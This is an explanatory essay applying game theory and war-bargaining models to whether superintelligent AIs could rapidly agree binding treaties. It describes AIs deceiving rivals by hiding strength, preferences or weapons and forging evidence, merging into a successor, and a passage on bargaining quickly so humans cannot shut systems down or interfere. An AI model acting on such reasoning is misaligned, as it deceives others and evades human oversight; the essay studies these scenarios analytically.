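# Could Superintelligent AI Systems Agree Binding Treaties Within Moments of Meeting?

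## What it would mean for AI systems to make a treaty on first contact

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In a treaty between superintelligences, two or more of these systems with conflicting goals would divide what they both want instead of fighting over it. The claim is that they would reach such a deal almost as soon as they discovered one another, and that none of them would then be able to cheat. No superintelligence exists, so nobody can check this by observation. The case for it rests on game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and on models that political scientists built to explain wars between states.

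### Where the idea comes from

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described an early version of this idea in July 2008 in a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. The message, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), compares two ways for companies to cooperate. Companies that trade bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of those costs but adds the permanent cost of keeping the people inside the firm working towards its owners' aims. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid this last problem by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, checking its design once, during construction, and handing it everything they own. He wrote that if the analysis is correct, any society of AIs may end up merging voluntarily into one.

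Ten years later, Scott Alexander gave a more vivid version in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-joking April Fools' Day post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a human-made AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting an alien AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Each has reasons to avoid a war. It might lose and disappear. Even the winner would have used resources for weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks, and might be left weak enough for a third party to finish off. A losing superintelligence might also do something desperate, such as destroying the universe. And if both can predict the result, fighting is unnecessary. So if both agree that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60 per cent, they can replace themselves with a single successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander called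 this a values handshake.

Neither Dai nor Alexander says how long any of this would take. The claim that it would take moments is a further inference from the speed of computers, and it needs its own argument.

People who discuss such treaties picture one of two meetings. In one, rival AIs arise on Earth at about the same time, built by different companies or governments. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay on worlds with several superintelligent AIs, deals with this setting and warns of long, indecisive wars with humanity as a civilian casualty. In the other, which Alexander describes, the AIs come from distant civilisations. His post assumes that each civilisation ends with one superintelligence in complete control at home. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of critical notes on the post, objects that several AIs might compete without any of them gaining control.

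The setting affects how hard a treaty would be to make. Rivals on Earth would share networks, suppliers and human overseers, and might be gaining strength quickly and at different rates. AIs from old civilisations may have stopped overtaking one another (this is conjecture), but they would meet with no shared history and very little knowledge of each other.

### The basic terms

A is the paperclip maker and B is the thumbtack maker. Each has a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent acts to maximise on average. So if A's utility is proportional to its share of the universe, A is indifferent between a certain 60 per cent of it and a 60 per cent chance of getting all of it. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no agreement, which in most versions of the story means war. Private information is anything one side knows about its own strength, aims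 or plans that the other does not.

A credible commitment is a promise that the other side has reason to believe will be kept, even when the party that made it would gain by breaking it. A binding agreement is one that the parties cannot break, or cannot gain by breaking.

Game theorists' standard test for whether an arrangement can survive with nobody to enforce it is whether it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. The best-known arrangement that fails this test is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

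| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each side 1, although each would get 2 from mutual cooperation. If "cooperate" means keeping a peace treaty and "defect" means a surprise attack, the table shows why two sides can both want peace and still fail to get it.

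### Why a settlement exists at all

Governments go to war even when they know it is costly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents two rational governments from agreeing on a settlement beforehand and avoiding those costs. In his simple model, A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs them c_A and c_B, measured on the same scale as the prize.

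War is then worth, on average, p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Suppose they agree instead that A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, which means x is less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer peace for every x between p − c_A and p + c_B.

With Alexander's odds, p is 0.6. Suppose the damage from war takes 0.1 from each side, so that war is worth 0.5 to the paperclip maker and 0.3 to the thumbtack maker. Both then do better than fighting if the paperclip maker gets any share between 0.5 and 0.7, which is called the settlement range. Its width is the sum of the two losses, so the harms Alexander lists (the weapons, the vulnerable winner, the wrecked universe) widen it. His 60-40 split lies in the middle only because the losses in this example are equal. If war took 0.02 from the paperclip maker and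 0.3 from the thumbtack maker, the range would run from 0.58 to 0.9, and the paperclip maker would have little reason to be content with 0.6.

Fearon's theorem depends on a few assumptions that he thought mild. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. Neither side may prefer an even chance at everything to a certain half. And the parties must be able to divide the prize finely enough for some split to fall inside the range. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that even sides that prefer to gamble have something to agree on, because a lottery with the same odds as the war would spare them both the losses of fighting.

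### Why rational parties might fight anyway

Even when there are deals that both parties would prefer to fighting, they may fail to find one or be unable to keep to it. Fearon gave three reasons why rational parties might still fight: private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent, an inability to commit, and indivisible stakes.

Private information can hide the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.75 while B puts its own at 0.55. If each expects to lose 0.1 by fighting, A will not take less than 0.65 and B will not take less than 0.45. Those demands add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to share. Two fully rational agents with the same evidence should arrive at the same odds, so A and B must have different information. This weakens Alexander's argument that superintelligences would both foresee the winner. A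 more intelligent agent can draw better conclusions from what it knows, but it may still lack a fact that an equally intelligent opponent is hiding.

Agreeing on the odds is not enough to prevent war either. Suppose both sides know that p is 0.6, and A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing whether B's cost of war is 0.02 or 0.3. If A demands 0.62, B accepts in both cases. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise A gets a war worth 0.5 to it. A does better on average with the larger demand whenever it thinks the chance of the higher cost is above 30 per cent, so it can be rational for A to run a serious risk of war.

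A has no reason to believe B if B tries to solve this problem by stating its costs. B wants A to demand less, so it has reason to claim that it is eager to fight whether or not it is. Fearon proved that in this model, claims that B loses nothing by making change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least where A does not choose its demand at random. Hard evidence might work better, but showing it can hurt the side that shows it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. To try to correct the Russian estimate, Japan would have had to explain how it meant to win, which would have spoiled the plan.

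An inability to commit can prevent a settlement even when neither side has any secrets. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players often cooperate because each can punish a betrayal later, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead cannot retaliate. A first-strike advantage can also eliminate the settlement range. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. With the same costs as before, A will refrain from attacking only if its share is above 0.65, and B will refrain only if A's share is below 0.55, so no share satisfies both. Each would still do better with a 60-40 split than with open war, but neither can trust the other not to attack. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages between states had often been large enough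 to cause war on their own. How large they would be between AIs is unknown.

Changes in relative strength have a similar effect. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values a payoff next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now, so the whole stream is worth 10. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, and a war in any later period with probability 0.8. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. If B waits, A will be strong enough to demand 0.9 of every later prize, so B would end up with only 1.9 even if A gave it the whole of today's prize. B therefore attacks. A permanent 60-40 split would have given them 6 and 4 instead of the 5 and 3 they expect from war, and A would gladly sign it today. But A cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength later, and B knows this even if it has no doubts about A's motives.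 An AI that is still improving itself would be in A's position.

Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie preventive wars, first strikes, and fights over things that themselves confer strength, such as strategic territory. For AIs, the natural equivalent of such territory would be computing hardware, because whoever gives some up in a settlement is weaker in the next round of bargaining.

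Of his three reasons for rational war, Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing, since parties can usually add side payments or take turns. Powell argued that even if only one side can have the prize, they can draw lots for it. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning the draw and B has a 0.4 chance, the draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from fighting. The loser might refuse to hand over the prize, but that is a failure of commitment, which is already one of Fearon's other reasons, so Powell reduces the three to two.

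Parties to a treaty therefore have to learn enough about each other to see the settlement range, agree on a division of the prize within it, and bind themselves to the result. They still have to choose a division even if Powell is right about indivisible stakes, because each extra hundredth for A is a hundredth less for B, and Fearon's model gives no reason to choose 0.6 over 0.68. In the paperclip story, most of this is already done. Alexander wrote of superintelligences that trust each other and agree on the odds, and he took the odds as the split.

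AIs might be better than states at learning about each other and binding themselves to agreements. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, applied Fearon's analysis to computer agents and argued that software could be much better than humans at making its inner workings legible and at promising "I will if you will". They presented their theorems as an upper bound on how well such agents could cooperate, and noted that AI systems at the time lacked these abilities.

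### What else has to be true

The arithmetic above requires agents with coherent goals. Dai had earlier argued against equating intelligence with optimisation, and in his message he replied only tentatively to his own argument, saying that once an AI has dealt with its other kinds of goals, such as answering philosophical questions, its work on the rest may look like optimisation. Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) added that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may be unwilling to merge into a rational successor yet willing to merge into an irrational one, so AIs with coherent goals may produce a successor without them.

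Fearon also treated each state as a single actor. An AI that runs as thousands of copies, or that answers to both a company and a government, may not behave like a single actor.

Some superintelligences might also not be disposed to make such deals. The Issawiki notes argue that AIs that start with different decision procedures could rewrite themselves many times and still end up with different ones, and that some of these AIs would have no use for values handshakes.

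The claim also assumes that the parties are roughly comparable in strength. A settlement range exists even if they aren't, but it is no longer interesting. If A would win a war with probability 0.98 and suffer losses of 0.01, it will insist on at least 0.97. If B's losses would be 0.1, B is better off surrendering everything than fighting. They could agree on those terms very quickly, but few people would call the agreement a treaty.

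Finally, war must be harmful to the AIs themselves. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, distinguished conflict that is harmful by human standards from conflict that is harmful by the standards of the AIs involved. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work.) A war that ruined the Earth for people might do very little harm to the AIs fighting it. In Fearon's model, the settlement range would then shrink to almost nothing, and the AIs would have almost no reason to look for a settlement.

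## How fast the negotiation itself could go

Fearon's model shows that deals better than war exist, but not how long the parties would need to reach one. Reaching a deal takes five steps, and faster thinking shortens some of them far more than others.

| Step | What sets its length | What faster thinking shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Distance and the speed of light | Nothing |
| Computation | Working out what each deal is worth and what the other side will accept | Nearly all of it |
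| Offers | The number of exchanges, each of which needs a message out and a message back | Perhaps the number of exchanges, but not the journey time of each |
| Checking | Reading the other side's code or evidence, and inspecting its machines | The reading, but not the inspection |
| Physical execution | Moving, dismantling or building hardware | The planning, but not most of the work |

At the speed of light, a message takes about 67 milliseconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres between opposite sides of the Earth, so an offer and its answer take about 133. Light is about a third slower in glass fibre, which raises these figures to roughly 100 and 200 milliseconds. If two AIs ran 300 metres apart in one data centre, a message would take about a millionth of a second. A message to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million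 light years away, so a reply from there would arrive some 5 million years after the question. The two AIs in Alexander's story therefore cannot settle anything by talking within moments of discovering each other, unless one has already sent out a representative with the authority to sign.

On Earth, signal delay matters only once everything else is very fast. Suppose an agreement takes ten exchanges between opposite sides of the planet, and human negotiators would need an hour to think about each. An AI that thinks a million times faster would need 36 milliseconds for all ten hours of thought, while the signals would take 1.3 seconds. Making the AI another thousand times faster would save almost nothing. But at a million times human speed, the AI can do 37 hours' worth of human thinking in the 133 milliseconds it waits for each reply, so either side could change its plans several times before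 the reply arrives.

Physically carrying out a treaty could take much longer than negotiating it. In one scenario for a treaty between rival AIs, just making the chips that would enforce it takes months. The parties could still sign within seconds, but like Fearon's gunslingers, they would have only each other's promises until the chips were running.

### Why the first offer can be enough

The number of exchanges an agreement takes depends on strategy. The standard answer comes from a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide. A proposes a split. If B accepts, the game ends. If B refuses, one period passes and B makes a counter-offer, and they keep taking turns with no limit on the number of rounds. Neither side has to stand by its earlier offers. Each period of delay reduces the value of a share, multiplying it by δ_A for A and by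 δ_B for B, where both numbers lie between 0 and 1.

Rubinstein looked for strategies that contain no empty threats, meaning threats that a player would rather not carry out when the time came. He proved that only one pair of strategies qualifies. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, survey the model and what later work did to it. Call A's share a when A makes the offer, and B's share b when B makes it. A has to give B as much as B could get by refusing, and has no reason to give more. If B refuses, it gets b one period later, which is worth δ_B × b now, so 1 − a = δ_B × b. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives 1 − b = δ_A × a. Putting the two together,

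a = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_Aδ_B).

B accepts this at once, because it would gain nothing by waiting.

Suppose each second of delay reduces the prize's value by 1 per cent for A and 3 per cent for B, and offers are one second apart. Then δ_A is 0.99 and δ_B is 0.97, and A gets 75.6 per cent if it makes the first offer and 74.8 per cent if B does. With ten seconds between offers, going first would matter more, and A would get about 79 per cent if it went first and 71 per cent if B did. As the gap between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and A's share tends to r_B/(r_A + r_B), where r_A and r_B are the rates at which the prize loses value for A and B. Here that is 3/(1 + 3), or 75 per cent.

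If both sides lost three times as much from delay, this split would stay the same. If only one side lost more, it would get a smaller share, but the parties would still agree on the first offer. So when both sides know everything relevant, time pressure affects who gets what but not whether they reach a deal. Engineers can already impose this order of moves on software. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) wrote alternating offers as rules for the messages that AI agents send one another.

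The possibility of war can change this split. In the earlier example, war was worth 0.5 to the paperclip maker and 0.3 to the thumbtack maker. If the paperclip maker is A, a 75-25 split would give the thumbtack maker 0.25, less than war is worth to it. According to Binmore and colleagues, a party's option to walk out changes the split only if it is worth more than the share that party would get by bargaining, and then the party gets exactly what the option is worth. So the thumbtack maker would get 0.3 and the paperclip maker 0.7, the most it could get without making war the better option for the thumbtack maker.

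The split changes if war could break out by accident while the parties talk. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared impatience with the risk that negotiations break down, and found that either gives the parties a reason to settle. If the risk of accidental war matters much more than impatience, the parties still agree immediately, but the split in this example moves towards 60-40, halfway along the settlement range.

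### Exceptions even without secrets

Immediate agreement depends on assumptions in the model that may not hold in a real negotiation, including how delay reduces what each side receives. If every second of delay takes the same small fixed amount from both sides, instead of a percentage of what they will receive, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the parties refuse offers for a while. This delay need not shrink as offers become more frequent. Binmore and colleagues question the assumption that fully informed rational players must reach an efficient agreement when they lose almost nothing by bargaining.

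Very fast offers can create a problem that slower ones avoid. If A and B can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and each loses less than 1 per cent by waiting one round, any division of the dollar can be an equilibrium. The problem arises when the smallest possible concession is larger than the loss from one more round. Binmore and colleagues thought it usually was not, but they were writing about people. Two AIs that trade offers every microsecond and lose 1 per cent per second would lose only one part in a hundred million per round. Rubinstein's unique answer would hold only if they could divide the prize at least that finely. Money and computing time might be that divisible, but control of a particular factory probably isn't.

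Adding a third party has a similar effect. The economist Avner Shaked gave an example in which three players take turns to propose a split and both of the others must accept. If a share received one round later is worth at least half as much, every possible split is an equilibrium. Shaked also changed when a player may leave a two-sided negotiation. In the usual version, a player can leave only after refusing an offer. If it can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses, it can present an offer as final, and in some equilibria the other side believes this. He had in mind markets where people make binding deals quickly by telephone, which is closer to how AIs would bargain than face-to-face negotiation is.

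How the parties act toward each other during the talks also matters. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the payoffs between offers depend on a game that the two sides play while they disagree. They found that the model can then have several equilibria. AIs that probed each other's networks while negotiating would be in this kind of situation.

People do not follow the theory closely. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the two sides different costs of delay, found that learning and fairness, as well as rationality, affected the outcome, and that the data fitted a model in which players tend to refuse unequal offers. This is weak evidence about superintelligences, but it shows that real players may not settle on the first offer, even though the theory proves that rational ones would.

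### Waiting to prove strength

Delay becomes a more serious problem again when one side has private information about how well it can hold out. Suppose A loses 0.02 of the prize for each second of delay. B loses either 0.05 per second, which makes it weak, or 0.01, which makes it strong, and only B knows which. As in Fearon's model, B can't prove it is strong just by saying so. To be believed, a strong B has to do something that a weak B would not find worth copying, and waiting is the obvious choice.

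Anat Admati and Motty Perry analysed this case in 1987, letting each side choose how long to wait before making a counter-offer. If A thinks it likely enough that B is weak (above 57 per cent with these numbers), A first demands the whole prize. A weak B gives in, but a strong B refuses, stays silent for 20 seconds and then demands the whole prize, and A accepts. The wait has to be 20 seconds because a weak B would lose the whole prize by waiting that long (20 × 0.05 = 1). The strong B loses only 0.2, so it ends up with 0.8. The result depends on some assumptions about what A concludes from B's silence.

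Faster messages do not shorten those 20 seconds, because the wait has to be long enough to cause a significant loss. If they all lost a thousand times less from each second of delay, the strong B would have to wait more than five hours. If they lost a thousand times more, 20 milliseconds would be enough, but the wait would still use up the same share of the prize. So superintelligences with secrets might finish bargaining within moments if they lost a great deal from each moment of delay, but they would still waste that share of the prize.

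### Reputations for stubbornness

Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000) found a similar delay in a model where each side suspects the other might be incapable of compromise. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains it with a carpet sale. A seller who values a carpet at $2,000 asks $10,000 for it, and a buyer who values it at $12,000 offers $4,000. Any price between their valuations would benefit both. But each thinks there is a small probability π that the other will never move from its first demand.

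A flexible seller and a flexible buyer therefore both pretend to be stubborn. Each waits for the other to give in, and gives in itself at a random moment. Suppose delay costs both sides a fraction r of their gains per unit of time. By holding out a little longer, the buyer risks losing some of the $2,000 it would gain at the seller's price, but it might get the $8,000 it would gain at its own. The buyer is indifferent between waiting and giving in if the seller concedes at a rate of r/3. The longer the standoff lasts, the more likely it seems that the other side really is stubborn. By time T = −3 ln(π)/r, a flexible player is certain of this and gives in.

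With r at 1 per cent per second and π at 1 per cent, T is about 23 minutes, though two flexible bargainers would settle after about two and a half minutes on average. The sale creates $10,000 of value, but each of them expects to gain only $2,000, the same as by giving in immediately. The other 60 per cent or so is lost to waiting. T does not depend on the time between offers. If r were a million times larger, the standoff would be a million times shorter but would still waste 60 per cent of the value.

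This model could fit AIs quite well. A developer might give an AI a demand it cannot change, or an AI might bind itself to one to get ahead of a rival. If the other side could not tell whether an AI's demand was fixed, a flexible AI could gain by pretending that its own was.

Schlegel and Sun propose that AI agents could avoid the standoff by verifiably forgetting how long it has lasted. An agent that doesn't know whether it has been bargaining for a second or an hour cannot become more willing to concede as time passes, so its opponent gains nothing by holding out. They work out the carpet sale only for the case where one side, the buyer, can forget. In the equilibrium they construct, the seller gives in, which removes the delay but also gives the buyer the carpet for $4,000. Each side would therefore want to be the one that forgets.

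### Would faster offers remove the delay?

According to one argument, the speed of AIs could itself solve much of this problem. The argument goes back to Ronald Coase, who in 1972 considered a monopolist selling a durable good. After selling to the keenest buyers at a high price, the monopolist will want to cut the price for everyone else. Buyers know this and wait. The faster the monopolist can cut the price, the less they lose by waiting, so it has to start with a low price.

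The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which A did not know whether B would lose 0.02 or 0.3 in a war. A could make only one demand, and was tempted to risk war by demanding 0.9. If A can return a millisecond later with a smaller demand, a B that would lose 0.3 has no reason to accept 0.9, since it expects a better offer almost immediately. A can foresee this and might as well ask for about 0.62 at the start.

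Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved a version of Coase's conjecture in 1986, and in 1988 Gul and Sonnenschein extended the idea to a seller and a buyer who alternate offers. They proved that the chance of bargaining lasting longer than any given time, however short, approaches zero as the gap between offers shrinks to zero.

The theorem has demanding conditions. Only the buyer has private information, and everyone knows that the buyer values the good more than the seller does. The seller must ask for more when it has reason to think the buyer values the good more highly. The buyer's own offers can change the seller's beliefs only in certain circumstances. Most importantly, the players must not change their behaviour as long as the seller's beliefs about the buyer stay the same. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed that the result depends heavily on this last condition,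 and Binmore and colleagues reject the general conclusion for that reason. Without the condition, long standoffs can be equilibria even when offers are very frequent, because each side treats any early concession by the other as a sign of weakness and then demands more.

Daniel Vincent (1987) showed that delay can still occur even when the condition holds, if the good's value to the buyer is correlated with its value to the seller. This exception probably matters most for treaties. A secret about B's own cost of war resembles a buyer's private taste, but a hidden weapon affects what war is worth to both sides, and so what each should accept. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect near-instant agreement when the secret is about military strength.

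Agreeing quickly can also hurt a party later if the parties expect to bargain again. Schlegel and Sun give an example in which a seller meets the same customer on two days, knowing only that the customer would pay somewhere between 0 and 1. The seller charges 0.3 on the first day and, if the customer buys, 0.6 on the second. A customer who would pay 0.5 therefore refuses the first day's price to avoid appearing willing to pay more. The seller also loses, earning 0.45 on average instead of the 0.5 it would earn if it could verifiably forget the first sale. An AI that expected further rounds of bargaining over computing hardware might reject a good early deal for the same reason.

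### Why people settle at the last minute

Human negotiators often use all the time they have. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) had people bargain in the laboratory within a time limit, and agreements clustered near the deadline. Changing the bargaining conditions affected this clustering much less than it affected other features of the outcome. Outside the laboratory, Williams (1983) found that 70 per cent of one sample of court cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

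Having less time can change both whether people agree and what they agree to. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports an experiment in which first proposals and concessions were very similar under high and low time pressure. But under high pressure, pairs were less likely to agree on an equal split and more likely to reach no agreement at all. The effect on disagreement was stronger for pairs whose first proposals conflicted more. In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, pressure affects only the division.

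Late agreements have at least two explanations, with different implications for AIs. *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* attributes them to bargainers who overestimate their bargaining power and wait for a firm deadline to prove them right. In that model, the effect disappears if the deadline is random and offers are very frequent. Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, attributes late agreements to rational agents who imitate stubborn ones, as in the carpet sale. These agents engage in brinkmanship when they are unsure when the deadline will arrive. Fast AIs facing an uncertain deadline would therefore settle early if excessive optimism is the main cause of delay, but might run risks up to the end if the main cause is reputation. Nobody knows which would apply to superintelligences, and experiments on language models under deadlines can offer only hints.

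### What might hurry AIs

If one side is gaining strength faster, the other loses more by waiting, so Rubinstein's formula would give it a smaller share. But his theorem assumes that neither side gains from delay, and an AI whose lead is growing might. That AI could prefer to keep talking, while its rival has the reason Powell described to attack early.

If striking first gave an advantage, every exchange would be dangerous, because the other side could be launching an attack while a system waited for its answer. A small risk of this kind would encourage a quick settlement. A large first-strike advantage could eliminate the settlement range, as in the earlier example, and then bargaining faster would not help. Each side might also hurry to commit to a demand before the other does.

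Third parties and human overseers would affect the bargaining differently, because they might end it at a moment neither AI chose. Suppose again that each second of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 per cent for A and 3 per cent for B, but that there is also a 10 per cent chance per second that humans shut both systems down, leaving each with nothing. Each second of delay then reduces the deal's expected value by about 11 per cent for A and 13 per cent for B, and A's share falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. A shared danger of interruption therefore moves the parties towards equal terms and gives both a reason to settle quickly. People would have little chance of stopping an exchange of offers that took a second or two, but they might have months to interfere with a treaty that required new hardware.

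## Finding out how strong the other side is and what it wants

An AI negotiating over a prize has a reason to look stronger than it is. In Fearon's model, the range of acceptable deals shifts with each side's odds of winning a war, so if A can raise B's estimate of A's chances by a tenth, it can ask for a tenth more of the prize. B has the same reason to exaggerate. Looking weak can sometimes help too, because a surprise attack works best on an enemy that isn't expecting much. A therefore can't be sure whether B is exaggerating its strength or hiding it.

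A system can also gain by hiding what it wants. Suppose A and B have two asteroids to divide, one of iron and one of copper. A values them equally, but B puts 0.9 of the total value on the iron and 0.1 on the copper. If B admits this, A can demand the copper and a third of the iron, which leaves B with 0.6. If B pretends to value them equally too, it can suggest taking one asteroid each, pick the iron and get 0.9.

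### What secrets cost ideal bargainers

Cleverer bargaining rules cannot completely solve this problem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller with one object and a single possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but has only a probability distribution for its worth to the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more. Their proof assumes that the two ranges of possible values overlap and have no gaps, the two values are independent, either party can refuse to take part, and no outsider contributes money.

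Making honesty profitable for both sides is difficult. The buyer has a reason to understate its value unless the price it pays is independent of the value it states. One solution is to charge the buyer exactly what the object is worth to the seller. By the same logic, the seller should receive exactly what the object is worth to the buyer. If the object is worth 0.2 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.2, the seller receives 0.6, and somebody else has to supply the missing 0.4. Other schemes arrange the payments differently, but any scheme that always produces the right trades needs outside money.

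The proof covers every possible way of bargaining, including any that a superintelligence might invent. In any negotiation between two rational parties, each could instead tell its value to a mediator, who then does whatever that party would have done in the negotiation. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by behaving differently in the original negotiation. So it is enough to study mediators to whom both parties tell the truth.

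In the standard example, each party's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value s asks for (2/3)s + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers (2/3)b + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48. They don't trade, although a sale at 0.5 would have left each 0.1 better off.

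Perfect trading would produce an average gain of 1/6. The best procedure produces 9/64, about 84 per cent of that. The parties miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the least to gain. An outsider who wanted every worthwhile trade to happen would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average, as much as the trades are worth.

These losses depend on the conditions of the theorem. If one party owns the object, it knows that it is the seller and has reason to exaggerate how much it values the object. But if each party owns half, both can state how much they value the object, and whoever states the higher value buys the other half for a third of that value. With the same uniform values, honesty is an equilibrium because neither party knows in advance whether it will buy or sell, and the object always goes to the party that values it more. Two AIs dividing unclaimed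 resources might therefore do better than two AIs trading things they already hold.

The theorem also does not apply if the two ranges of values do not overlap, because a fixed price between them is always acceptable to both sides. Some of the secrets that matter in war fall under this exception. If A and B agree that A would win with probability 0.6, but neither knows what the other would lose by fighting, a 60-40 split is better than war for both, whatever those losses are. A might still risk war by demanding more, as in the earlier example, but a rule that always divides the prize according to the odds would prevent the war.

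Secrets about the odds of winning are worse. Suppose B may have a hidden reserve of weapons. A would win with probability 0.7 without the reserve and 0.4 with it, and fighting would take 0.1 from each side. Both sides prefer peace if A gets between 0.6 and 0.8 when there is no reserve, or between 0.3 and 0.5 when there is one, so no single split works in both cases. If A can make only one demand, B would accept 0.5 in either case. But if A thinks the chance that there is no reserve is above 40 per cent, it does better on average by demanding 0.8 and risking war.

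### Would superintelligences agree on the odds?

In his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander wrote only that both AIs "might" know who would win. A stronger version of the claim is that war happens only when at least one side is mistaken about how it would go, and that sufficiently rational agents would correct their mistakes and agree to the result without fighting.

But correcting mistakes in reasoning is not enough if one side is hiding a fact from the other, as in Fearon's model. A might work out a good deal about B's weapons from B's energy use or history. B, being just as intelligent, would know which traces A was looking for and could remove them or plant false ones.

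B could send A its source code and an inventory of its weapons, but A would have to verify that the inventory is complete and that B really runs this code. DiGiovanni and Clifton list proving which code an agent runs among the practical obstacles to their own scheme. Greater intelligence presumably makes AIs better at both forging evidence and detecting forgeries, and nobody knows whether they could detect each other's forgeries.

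Predicting the war also takes a lot of computing power when the opponent is equally capable. What B would do depends on what it expects A to do, which depends on what A expects of B. An exact simulation of B could need about as much computing power as B itself uses, so an A with similar hardware might have little left for its own planning. Approximations that need less computing power could still give usable odds, but two AIs that use different approximations may get different answers. They could agree to run one shared simulation, but each would have to enter its secrets.

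Another proposal is to fight a small war and treat the result as binding. Schlegel and Sun mention the precedent of the Battle of the 300 Champions, in which two Greek states each sent 300 elite soldiers to fight in place of their armies. According to Herodotus, both sides then claimed victory, and the armies fought anyway. Even if both sides accept the result, a small war tests only the weapons they choose to use in it, and a side with a secret weapon may prefer to save it.

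So agreement on the odds is plausible only if the AIs can show each other reliable evidence and are willing to do so.

### When silence reveals weakness

Sometimes the truth comes out simply because a side is able to prove it. Suppose B's chance of winning a war is 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, all equally likely as far as A knows, and B can prove the true figure without any loss to itself. If B never proved anything, A would assume the average, 0.4. B therefore gains by proving its chance if it is 0.5 or 0.6. If B stays silent, A can then infer that its chance is 0.4 or below, with an average of 0.3, so B now gains from proof at 0.4 as well. That lowers the average for a silent B to 0.25, so B also gains from proof at 0.3. Only a B at 0.2 has nothing to gain from proof, so A can infer that figure if B stays silent.

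Economists call this unravelling, and DiGiovanni and Clifton trace it to 1981 papers by Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman. Unravelling avoids the Myerson-Satterthwaite problem because that theorem assumes that the parties can't prove their claims about their values.

Unravelling can fail if A is not sure that B can prove anything. Suppose there is an even chance that B has no means of proof. A silent B might then be a strong one that cannot show it. In equilibrium, A puts a silent B's chance of winning at about 0.36, so a B whose true chance is 0.2 or 0.3 does better to say nothing, because A can't distinguish it from a B that has no means of proof. Such uncertainty seems likely on first contact, when neither AI knows what the other can demonstrate or what it would accept as proof. Disclosure can also fail if it uses up B's resources or harms B in some other way.

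It can also fail in a way that is particularly relevant to war. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted an example in which B has a weak point in one of two places. A would gain by striking the right place but lose more by striking the wrong one, so it strikes neither while it has to guess. Inspectors who came to measure B's strength would also find the weak point.

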